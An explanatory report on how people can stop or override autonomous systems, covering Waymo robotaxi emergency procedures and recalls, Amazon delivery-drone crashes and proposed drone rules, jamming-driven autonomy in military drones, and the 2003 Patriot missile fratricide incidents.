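A Waymo passenger can tell the car to pull over by pressing a button on its screen or in the phone app. The software chooses where to stop, so the car may keep driving for some distance. Passengers can also call support staff, who may not be able to do much more than the passengers can. In December 2024, Mike Johns filmed such a call from a Waymo that kept circling a car park in Scottsdale, Arizona, while the agent asked him to open the app. Waymo said the delay lasted about five minutes.

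An open door also keeps the car from driving off. This gives a passenger at the kerb a simple way to end a trip, but it is little help on a fast road, where some passengers in Wuhan were afraid to get out. A car is also stranded if its passenger forgets to shut the door, and in early 2026 Waymo was paying DoorDash couriers in Atlanta to close doors left open.

### Police and fire crews

Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) tells emergency crews how to deal with the company's electric Jaguars. A Jaguar should pull over and stay there when a police car flashes its lights behind it. Waymo's staff can then lower the windows, unlock the doors and ask the officer whether the car may continue.

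A crew that finds a Jaguar in its way has more to do. Put in order, the guide's steps are roughly these:

1. Call Waymo's 24-hour hotline, or scan the code on a front side window, and give the car's number plate and location. A remote worker can confirm that the car will stay stopped.
2. Open a door and keep it open. If the doors are locked, ask Waymo to unlock them, or break a window if someone has to get in at once.
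3. Chock the wheels, because the car can still roll.
4. To drive the car, ask Waymo's staff to authorise manual mode, by phone or by pressing a button on the steering wheel that starts a call. The staff may ask for proof of identity.
5. To turn the car off, press the power button, which works only after step 4.
6. If the button fails, cut two cables of the 12-volt system under the bonnet, or disconnect the main battery under the rear seat.

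Of these methods, only opening a door and cutting the power hold the car without Waymo's agreement. The parking brake would also hold it, but a crew can't apply it by hand while the car is in autonomous mode. Such locks on the controls make it harder for a passenger or thief to take over. But a firefighter who wants to drive the car five metres also has to wait for somebody to answer the phone, which could take a long time during San Francisco's blackout.

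Cutting the power can make the car harder to move. The Jaguar needs its 12-volt supply to shift out of Park, and the recommended towing method requires the electrical system to be on. The guide also tells crews to open the boot before they cut the cables, but the boot's electric latch doesn't work in autonomous mode, so a crew that can't reach Waymo apparently can't open it. If Waymo doesn't answer in an emergency, the guide allows crews to move the car by any appropriate means, but warns that this will probably damage its sensors.

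A phone call to the company can work well when one car is stuck and the line is free. FireRescue1 describes body-camera footage of a Phoenix police officer talking to a Waymo representative while the car moved out of an intersection. Inconsistent roadwork signs had caused the problem. According to the dispatch record, the officer was unable to issue a citation to the computer.

Waymo has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person, at over 150 agencies. According to EMS1, it has also launched a free online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association, which is open to tow operators as well. This training should help in the cities where Waymo operates, but the company has a separate guide for its other vehicle, the Ojai, and every other robotaxi company has its own procedures. A worker can recognise a factory's red emergency-stop button without knowing who built the machine,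 but Waymo's guide to the Jaguar shows no such button on the outside of the car.

### A stop that anyone can use

On 21 January 2023, a Cruise robotaxi drove into the scene of a fire in San Francisco and headed toward the hoses on the road. The city told state regulators that firefighters could not stop it until they smashed its front window. However, breaking a window is not a reliable way to stop a driverless car. On Waymo's Jaguar, an open door prevents autonomous driving, and breaking a window only helps a crew reach the door handle.

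In July 2023, protesters from a group called Safe Street Rebel stopped Cruise and Waymo cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stood still with their hazard lights flashing. The group opposed a plan to let both companies expand their paid driverless services in San Francisco. Waymo called the tactic vandalism, although a cone normally does no damage and anyone can lift it off.

People have also blocked driverless cars to harass the passengers. In 2024, two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number. The car could not go forward without hitting them, so it waited. A human driver might have reversed or edged forward until they moved.

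On 8 June 2025, during protests against immigration raids, people burned at least five Waymo cars in downtown Los Angeles. The company withdrew its cars from the area, so a small number of people ended the service for a whole district. Burning cars also endanger the crews who respond. Waymo's guide says that a battery fire gives off toxic vapours and can take up to 24 hours to put out, and suggests that crews consider letting the battery burn while they protect its surroundings.

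If anyone can stop a vehicle from outside, pranksters and attackers can too, but requiring people to prove who they are may delay a firefighter too long. A car ten metres from a fire hose and moving at 10 miles per hour reaches it in just over two seconds, which is too soon for even a very fast hotline to help.

Waymo's guide sensibly lets anyone open a door without identification but requires authorisation before anyone drives. An unnecessary stop usually causes a delay of a few minutes, whereas a stranger in manual mode could steal the car or drive it into people. The case for letting anyone stop a car is weaker when the person stopping it is targeting the passenger, or when protesters stop dozens of cars at once. The cars' cameras record anyone who interferes with them, which probably deters some people but did not deter the crowd in Los Angeles.

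### Hand signals and traffic breaks

A cone on the bonnet physically obstructs the car, but a row of cones across a lane or an officer's raised hand stops it only if the software recognises the signal and interprets it correctly. Waymo's cars failed to do this several times in 2026.

One failure involved a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while crews clear debris or a crash ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by a first traffic break in California but slowing down and staying behind the police. In November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to overtake the police. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked that too. An officer had to swerve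 in front of the car to slow it down.

Hogan argues that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of following rules, and that software struggles when police improvise. But the law already requires drivers to obey police officers, so a missing rule can't be the whole problem. The software also has to recognise that an officer weaving a patrol car across the road is giving an order. Hogan doubts that the Waymo would have hit anything, and thinks the danger is that a car will drive down a road that workers or police believe is closed.

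Waymo found a different error at intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. A car might stop correctly when the officer signalled but then fail to stay stopped, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on the recall notice. The recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it announced the recall.

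An order to stop should last until the officer lifts it, even if a lorry passes between the officer and the car. The software therefore has to retain the order when the car can no longer detect the officer. Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), concerned a similar mistake. In both recalls, the car stopped correctly but moved off too soon. It could consult a remote agent before moving off, but on East Oltorf Street in Austin the agent released the car too early.

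If a robotaxi obeyed every hand signal, someone who isn't a police officer could wave it through a red light, a problem Hogan raises. Waymo's guide distinguishes between holding a car and driving it, and that distinction would also be useful here. A car could stop for almost anyone who signals it to, but require much better evidence of authority before entering an intersection against the lights.

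### Closed lanes and the freeway ban

Road crews close a lane with signs and cones, which are meant to stop every driver without anyone standing there. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases in which they failed to stop Waymo's cars. On 11 and 19 April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given priority to avoiding another hazard, or both.

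Waymo stopped its freeway trips after the May incidents and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, slow down in them and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone. It began resuming freeway trips on 25 June.

The fix did not solve the problem. Rivers reports that the papers for the next recall list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, a total of 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. The comparison is rough because the fleet had grown, Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and the earlier report mentions other events that it doesn't count. Still, the figures don't show a large improvement. None of the autumn incidents involved a collision or an injury.

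At least 15 of the 24 cases happened in groups, with five on one day, seven on another and three on a third. Cars that run the same software are likely to misread a closure in the same way, so road workers who see one robotaxi drive in should expect others. A company that learned of the first entry quickly enough could keep the rest of its fleet off that stretch of road, but Waymo has not disclosed how soon its staff knew.

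California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November and made the order public six days later. It cited the traffic break and three cars that had entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. These are probably the three cars from 9 November, although Potter dates their entry to 5 November in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A DMV spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the incidents happened after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May events.

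The DMV's order applies only in California, but Waymo also paused its freeway trips elsewhere. Waymo had offered these trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The company told Paoletto that it wanted to "evaluate our performance". It then filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November, one for closed lanes and one for manually controlled intersections, each covering 4,488 vehicles.

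By 30 November Waymo still had no permanent fix for closed lanes and was preventing further incidents by keeping its cars off freeways. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. The DMV has given no timetable.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed to its overall record of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That record is relevant to whether robotaxis should be on the road at all, but it is weak evidence about their safety in work zones. The DMV was right to consider these incidents separately, because a car drives only a tiny share of its miles near road workers and could be unusually dangerous to them without much effect on the overall crash rate.

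A ban applies whether or not a car can recognise a traffic cone, but it takes days to impose, so it can't protect the crew whose road closure the first car enters.

### California's rules of April 2026

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the rules that the state adopted on 28 April. Several of them give outsiders more power over the cars:

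- Companies must give first responders access to the cars' manual override systems, and update their plans for working with them every year.
- Companies must provide a two-way communication link and answer first responders within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message.
- Remote drivers and remote assistants must meet standards for licensing and training.
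- Police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, which solves the Phoenix dispatcher's problem.
- The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars may drive.

The 30-second limit for answering calls addresses the long waits on Waymo's hotline during the blackout. But the DMV's summary gives no deadline for authorising manual mode or moving the car. A company could meet the 30-second limit even if the staff who answer are unable to help.

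The two-minute limit applies to how quickly a company orders its cars to leave or avoid an area, not to how quickly they do so. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the DMV changed its definition of an avoidance area after comments that a draft went beyond state law. The definition now refers to the company's duty to "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area. A car at 25 miles per hour covers 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so it could drive into a small zone before the order arrives, and a car boxed in by traffic can't leave even after it receives the order.

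Still, the rule improves on voluntary cooperation, which failed on Grant Avenue during the blackout. Waymo now has a legal deadline for passing such messages to its cars.

AB 1777, a state law behind these rules, has applied since July 2026. Neither the DMV nor the companies appear to have published hotline response times or the results of any geofence orders since then, so it is hard to tell whether companies comply. The freeway ban shows that the DMV is willing to restrict a company's operations, but not how quickly companies answer hotline calls.

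Inspectors could test the hotline cheaply by making unannounced calls. If they made 59 calls and the company answered all of them within 30 seconds, they could be 95% confident that it answers at least 95% of such calls in time. Some calls would have to be made on busy evenings, because a line that works on an ordinary day may fail when hundreds of cars are stuck. Officials could test geofence orders with drills and record how long the last car took to leave.

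The DMV has also stopped collecting disengagement reports, which it says gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report system failures, hard braking and immobilisations of driverless cars. Immobilisation reports could eventually show how often a stuck car needs help from a person at the scene, if the DMV publishes them in enough detail.

### Cars without a steering wheel

Some newer robotaxis, including Zoox's vehicle and Tesla's Cybercab, have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so people outside can't get in and drive one away. They can still stop one by standing in front of it, and could open a door or cut the power if the design allows it.

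| Action | Who can do it | Company's help needed? | Possible without a steering wheel or pedals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the car's path | Anyone | No | Yes |
| Open a door | Anyone who can reach the handle | Only if the door is locked | Yes, if the design stops the car |
| Cut the power | Trained crew | No | Yes, if the crew can reach the cut-off |
| Drive the car away | Authorised person | Yes | No |
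| Order cars out of an area | Local emergency officials | Yes, to pass on the order | Yes |
| Restrict a permit | State regulator | No | Yes |

People at the scene moved some of the stopped cars in both San Francisco and Wuhan. A crew that finds a Cybercab blocking a fire station entrance would have to tow it, push it aside or get the company to move it.

The DMV's rules suggest that a remote driver could be one substitute for manual controls. Their definition of immobilisation counts a remote driver's support for a car without manual controls as "manual intervention", along with a person driving a car that has them. Remote support could work well for a single car with a good connection, but it would work poorly if a power cut took down the phone network or the company had more stuck cars than remote drivers. Zoox doesn't let its remote staff drive at all, so its vehicles would seem to need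 another method.

A handheld controller, like the key fobs that let people park some cars from outside, could work without a network. But a fire engine can't carry a different controller for each company, so manufacturers would have to agree on a common one, with some way to keep thieves from using it.

US federal rules don't require a driverless car to have a control that lets police or firefighters stop or move it. NHTSA sets standards for how vehicles are built, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. A manufacturer whose design doesn't comply can ask for an exemption, and in August 2025 NHTSA granted Zoox one for demonstration rides. The next month the agency announced three rulemakings to adapt its standards to vehicles without manual controls, covering matters such as gear selectors, windscreen wipers and lights. Tesla certified that its Cybercab complies, and NHTSA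 is examining that certification.

Federal law prevents states from setting a different standard for any aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal standard covers. No federal standard covers an override that people outside the vehicle can use, so California is probably free to require one. California's rules don't apply in Austin, where the Cybercab carries passengers.

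## Delivery drones: lost links, automatic landing and manual control

In most emergencies a stopped car is safer than a moving one, and anyone can keep a robotaxi in place by standing in front of it. But nobody can reach a delivery drone in flight, and one that hovers on its propellers falls as soon as the propellers lose power.

Amazon's current delivery drone, the MK30, weighs about 78 pounds (35 kilograms) without a package and flies at up to 400 feet and 73 miles per hour, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Without air resistance, an MK30 falling from 66 metres would hit the ground with about as much energy as a 1.5-tonne car moving at 20 kilometres per hour. Using an off switch is therefore safe only on the ground, and designers give drones several other ways to end a flight.

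### From holding to termination

The mildest response is to hold, which means the drone hovers, or circles if it has fixed wings, while a person or the software deals with a problem such as a nearby helicopter. An operator can order a hold, and many drones also start one automatically when the radio link drops briefly. Holding drains the battery, so it postpones the decision by a few minutes at most.

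Delivery drones commonly return to base automatically after a long loss of contact or when the battery is low. To do this, a drone needs enough charge for the trip, a clear route and a reliable estimate of its position.

A drone that can't get home has to land at once. Amazon calls its procedure for this a safe contingent landing. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that bad weather, obstacles, air traffic or several simultaneous system failures can trigger it. The MK30 switches from forward to vertical flight and scans for a clear spot. Amazon compares the procedure to an airliner diverting to another airport, according to Washington Examiner's *FAA investigating Amazon after drone cuts internet cable*. The comparison is too favourable, because an airliner diverts to a runway, whereas an MK30 has to find open ground in a neighbourhood. In September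 2022, a drone from Alphabet's delivery company Wing made a precautionary landing near Brisbane and came to rest on an 11,000-volt power line, where it caught fire.

Some drones also carry a parachute, which software fires when it detects a fall or a violent tilt. A drone descending at 5 metres per second would land with about one-fiftieth of the energy of the 66-metre fall. But nobody can steer a drone under a parachute, and if the parachute opened at 60 metres in a wind of 8 metres per second, the drone would drift almost 100 metres before landing. A parachute also needs height to open, so it cannot help a drone that hits a cable just above the rooftops.

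The last resort is flight termination, which deliberately and irreversibly ends the flight, such as by cutting the motors. This makes sense when a drone is heading for an airport or a crowd. A person can order it, preferably over a radio channel separate from the ordinary controls. Software can also trigger it when the drone crosses a geofence, a boundary on its map. A false trigger drops a working drone on whatever is below, so the designer has to weigh that danger against the danger of waiting.

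### When the link or the position fails

When the link is lost, a person on the ground can't override the drone, because commands travel over the connection that has failed. The drone follows a plan that people chose before take-off. A robotaxi that loses contact can wait where it is, but a drone has to complete its plan before the battery runs out.

That plan includes how long the drone waits before treating the link as lost. ArduPilot, a widely used open-source flight-control program, has an optional safeguard that by default reacts after five seconds without a message from the ground station. A drone flying at the MK30's top speed would cover 163 metres in that time. With a shorter wait, however, harmless dropouts would abort many flights.

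Losing satellite positioning is harder to handle, because the drone needs to know where it is to hold its position or return. Its other sensors can keep it level and at a steady height, but it drifts with the wind. In a wind of 5 metres per second, it could drift 300 metres in a minute. Cameras that track the ground can reduce this drift. By default, ArduPilot lands the drone when its position becomes unreliable. In war, combatants use jammers to block satellite positioning deliberately.

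Swiss accident investigators examined two crashes in 2019 of Swiss Post drones built by the American company Matternet. In January, an electrical fault cut off one drone's satellite positioning, and it came down by parachute in Lake Zurich. In May, another drone opened its parachute, but the line connecting the two broke, and the drone hit the ground about 50 metres from a group of small children. A person could hardly have helped in the second crash, since the last safety device had already failed.

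### One person and many drones

The MK30 takes off, flies and lands by itself, and Wing's and Zipline's drones also fly their routes automatically. Staff supervise the drones remotely and give commands such as hold, return or land. The conditions the FAA attaches to each company's permissions limit how many drones one person may oversee. Press reports in 2025 put Wing's limit at 32 drones per pilot. Current limits for Zipline and Amazon are less widely reported.

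Thirty-two drones per pilot is about three-quarters of Waymo's 43 cars per agent, and well above the 2 to 12 vehicles that most laboratory studies suggest. It leaves the pilot little time to deal with drones one at a time. If a storm arrived and the pilot spent 20 seconds on each drone, the last would wait more than ten minutes, while an MK30 takes only about six minutes to fly its maximum delivery distance of 7.5 miles. The pilot therefore needs a single command that applies to every drone. Each drone also needs its own sensible way of carrying out that command, because 32 drones that all returned at once might have to queue for the same landing pads.

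### Crashes at Amazon's test range

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first had dropped its package and returned to land when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres). Four minutes later, a second drone cut power at 183 feet. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, faulty readings from the lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) had caused the software to treat the drones as if they were on the ground.

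The NTSB's probable cause, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, was an incorrect altitude reading due to a recent software update. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain, but FLYING notes that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day.

Amazon's previous model also had two metal switches underneath that pressed in when the drone touched down. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the drone registered a landing only when at least two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30 and says it has found ways to replicate them. It rejects the suggestion that they would have prevented the crashes. Still, a switch pressed by the ground is unlikely to fail for the same reason as a laser, which makes it valuable as a backup.

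A fall from 66 metres takes 3.7 seconds, so nobody could realistically have saved the first drone. But someone who saw it fall had four minutes to order the second to hold. The second drone would still have had to land with the same software before its battery ran out, but it could have done so away from people and property.

Two months later, Amazon tested the safe contingent landing at Pendleton. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, but hit the cart and came to a stop on the ground. It then took off unexpectedly, began to oscillate and crashed.

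The drone was briefly on the ground, the only state in which cutting the motors is harmless. A pilot with 215 hours on the model was in charge, but the NTSB doesn't give the time between the landing and the second take-off, so it is unclear whether the pilot had a chance to cut the power. The cause was the drone's failure to stay clear of the obstacle. A test like this one, with a cart, is supposed to expose such problems before they occur in a customer's garden.

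### The crane in Tolleson

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s making commercial flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart, according to the NTSB's factual reports on each drone.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at the building site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstructions |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
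| 09:47:24 | The first drone sets off |
| 09:49:03 | The first drone's data stop about 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone sets off |
| 09:58:04 | The second drone starts to drop from about 200 feet |
| 09:58:08 | Contact with the second drone ends about 160 feet east of the crane |

Amazon's crews scanned the surroundings twice a day, and the next scan was due at about midday. The crane therefore stood near the drones' planned height of 200 feet for about two hours without a scan that could have revealed it. The drones' own sensors did not prevent either collision.

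A supervisor could easily have prevented the second accident. More than seven minutes passed between the end of the first drone's data and the second drone's departure, so the supervisor needed only a reason to delay the launch, not any flying skill. The NTSB has not said when Amazon's staff noticed that they had lost the first drone. A simple rule could have kept the second drone on the ground: when a drone disappears on a route, no other drone uses that route until a person has found out why. This rule would make some parcels late whenever a drone merely lost its connection.

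The crane operator was the first person on the site to learn of the danger and stopped work, but had no evident way to stop the flights. Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day and, after finishing an internal review, said they would resume a day later (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, told the FAA that two crashes into one obstacle pointed to "a systemic problem".

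### Cables and rooftops

On 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a customer's garden. It made a safe contingent landing, and nobody was hurt. "This was not a crash," an Amazon spokesperson said in The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable*. The FAA investigated, but the NTSB decided the incident was too minor to investigate. Early in 2026, another MK30 crashed into an apartment building in Richardson, a suburb of Dallas, according to FLYING.

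On 20 November 2026, an Amazon MK30 drone that had just made a delivery in Huntington Woods, Michigan, hit a line and crashed onto a garage roof. According to CBS News' *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods home*, the utility, DTE, said the drone had become tangled in an electric line. But *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable* (Javed and Schwartz, 2026) identifies the line as a communications cable. DTE cut the power so crews could remove the wreck. The FAA and the NTSB are investigating, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*.

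A supervisor would probably have had no time to prevent either cable strike. The MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet (4 metres). If it then climbs at 2 metres per second, it reaches a cable 8 metres up in two seconds. To intervene, the supervisor would have to be watching that drone at that moment and notice a thin wire on a screen. A person could do more good before the flight by checking each delivery spot for wires and refusing the risky ones.

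In Michigan, the useful human intervention came from the utility after the crash, because a command to the drone can't make a live wire safe for a recovery crew.

These incidents don't give a crash rate. Amazon's drones passed 100 deliveries in 2023, and the company had not published a newer total by November 2025. Wing and Zipline had together made more than 2 million deliveries by then, so comparing companies by the number of news reports would be unfair to whichever flies most.

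### The proposed US rule

American companies need special permission to fly drones beyond the operator's sight, and only about 240 operators have it, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a standard set of rules for such flights.

Under the proposal, an operations supervisor would be responsible for a company's flights, and flight coordinators would oversee the drones directly. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark proposed rule may open American skies to expanded commercial drone deployments* explains that both would need training but not a pilot's certificate. The coordinators would give high-level commands through the automated system rather than fly the drones themselves. Industry groups objected that this effectively rules out traditional manual control, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Autonomy Global's *The Delta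 Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* notes that one person could oversee a whole fleet in some circumstances.

The FAA justifies dropping the certificate by arguing that the pilot's role has shrunk as drones have become more autonomous. In its preamble, quoted by the drone news site DroneXL (2025), the agency states that companies increasingly depend on "technology rather than human interaction or intervention" to keep flights safe. This describes delivery drones accurately but doesn't show that the technology is good enough, and the crane incident in Tolleson is evidence that it sometimes falls short.

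DroneUp, a drone delivery company, opposes removing the remote pilot role because it thinks this would undermine the certification standards on which aviation safety depends. A contributor to DroneXL suggests keeping Part 108 largely as proposed but adding a separate path for low-risk flights, such as mapping, with a certificated pilot in the loop. The separate path would suit small operators who fly one drone at a time, but it wouldn't assign a pilot to each of Amazon's drones.

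None of the Amazon crashes makes a strong case for hand-flying. The Pendleton drones fell too fast and the cables were too close for manual control to help, and the second Tolleson drone only needed to stay on the ground. Manual control also needs a working link, and a person who takes the controls of one drone stops watching the other 31. As Bainbridge pointed out, operators' manual skills can also fade when they rarely use them.

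But accident files leave out successful rescues, such as a pilot steering a drone to an empty field when its landing sensor gives false readings. Designers may also have failed to foresee some failures for which "hold", "return" and "land" are all wrong. The objection therefore has some merit for unusual failures that develop slowly. A trained pilot may also be quicker to see that a missing drone is a reason to ground the rest, but the FAA could require flight coordinators to have that knowledge without requiring them to fly.

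Companies would have to report unplanned landings, loss of control and property damage above $500. Combined with flight counts, these reports would make it possible to compare companies fairly. They would be more useful if they also recorded whether a person intervened and whether the intervention helped.

Another part of the proposal would move some of the responsibility to the pilots of crewed aircraft. In certain areas, pilots whose aircraft don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones, even though they may be unable to see them. The FAA reopened public comment on this provision in January 2026.

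The final rule has been under White House review since 10 July 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that it was still unpublished on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline. It is therefore not yet known whether the FAA has kept the limits on manual control.

### Europe's credit for safer failures

European regulators first consider the harm a drone could do if it went out of control. Their method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), gives each operation a ground-risk score that rises with the drone's size and speed and the density of people below. The operator can lower the score with safeguards such as a parachute.

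Version 2.5 of the method gives a score of 6 to a drone that is up to 3 metres across, flies no faster than 35 metres per second (a little above the MK30's top speed) and operates over a suburb with between 500 and 5,000 people per square kilometre. A parachute lowers the score by one point if it is supported by medium-quality evidence and by two if the evidence is high-quality. In airspace with few other aircraft, going from 6 to 4 reduces the required level of assurance from V to III on a scale of six. Less assurance means less testing and paperwork, which gives companies a strong commercial reason to fit a good parachute.

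Each point represents roughly a tenfold change in risk, so a two-point credit implies that the parachute removes about 99% of the danger to people on the ground. Tests rarely prove that much. Manufacturers certifying parachutes to ASTM F3322, a widely used standard for small drones, have typically reported about 45 successful deployments. With no failures, that shows with 95% confidence only that the parachute fails less than 6.4% of the time. This is enough for the one-point credit if a drone under an open parachute is nearly harmless. On test results alone, the two-point credit would take about 300 deployments without a failure, though regulators can also consider the design. The tests must also cover the whole system, because in the Zurich crash the canopy opened but the line failed.

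SORA treats flight termination separately, as a way to keep an off-course drone from leaving its planned area. For riskier surroundings, version 2.0 required the chance of leaving that area to be below one in 10,000 per flight hour. Amazon aims to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030. If each took 12 minutes in the air, a fleet that just met this European limit could have drones leave their planned area 10,000 times a year. A termination system would then have to work thousands of times, but there are few published figures on how reliably such systems work in service.

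The ground risk score in SORA, the European method, can show that a falling drone is unlikely to hit anyone, but it doesn't measure whether a company would stop launching after the first drone hits a crane. SORA covers that through separate requirements for procedures and crew training, which are harder to test than a parachute.

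## Military drones and uncrewed boats

Military drones often lose their radio link because an enemy has jammed the signals that carry commands to the drone and video back to its pilot. The enemy chooses where to put the jammers, so contact tends to fail near the target, when a person might want to call off the attack. Delivery drones, which usually lose the link by accident, then fly home or land as their operators planned, but a military drone that turned back whenever it met a jammer would never reach a defended target.

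### Why jamming leads to autonomy

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, describes dependence on this link as the critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. In Ukraine, pilots steer many small attack drones by live video, and the last few hundred metres are the hardest. The drone is flying low, where hills and buildings block the signal, and is far from its pilot but close to the enemy's jammers. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres away and a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter is 500 metres away, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 400 times as strong as the pilot's.

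Developers have responded with terminal autonomy, in which software completes the last part of an attack. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and selects it on the screen while the link still works. The software then tracks the target on camera and steers towards it, even if the pilot loses contact. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone that loses its link 400 metres from the target flies for about 14 seconds without human control. A person has still chosen the target, but nobody can stop the attack during those seconds if a civilian approaches the target or the software switches to another object.

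As an alternative to autonomy, both armies counter jamming with drones controlled through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind them. Radio jammers can't affect the fibre, so the pilot keeps control until impact, but the spool adds weight and limits the range, and the fibre can snag or break.

It is hard to tell how widely Russia and Ukraine use terminal autonomy. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as routine in Ukraine, but doesn't say what share of drones have them. Its estimate that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions covers all drones, including those that people fly all the way to the target. The paper is also inconsistent about full autonomy. It says that nobody has fielded a drone that can do everything from planning its route to choosing its target, and that Russia's V2U comes closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding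 fully autonomous systems. CSIS argues that the United States should adopt autonomy faster, which gives it a reason to stress Russia's lead. The narrower claim that software commonly helps a pilot find or follow a target is safer to rely on.

Armies would want more autonomy even without jamming, because their drones need so many people. A typical strike with one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander. That is a fan-out of at most a third of a drone per person, compared with Waymo's 43 cars per agent.

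### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failure of human control over an automated weapon occurred during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at incoming aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are far more friendly aircraft to confuse with missiles. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but changed its practice during the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked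 on Patriot for over 35 years, had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that the change would cause trouble.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. Patriot's software classified it as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile heading straight for the battery. The crew's equipment sent the aircraft an electronic identification request and got no reply, so the crew launched a missile. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

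The crew had about one minute to decide, more than twice as long as the slowest driver took in Eriksson and Stanton's takeover experiment. They launched the missile themselves, so they wrongly approved an attack rather than failing to veto one in time. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew's knowledge and Army training mattered more than the time they had. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit a descending jet because they covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for one of the two identification signals that coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder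 had failed, probably because of a power fault that set off no warning in the cockpit. The US investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted another check before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for a target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

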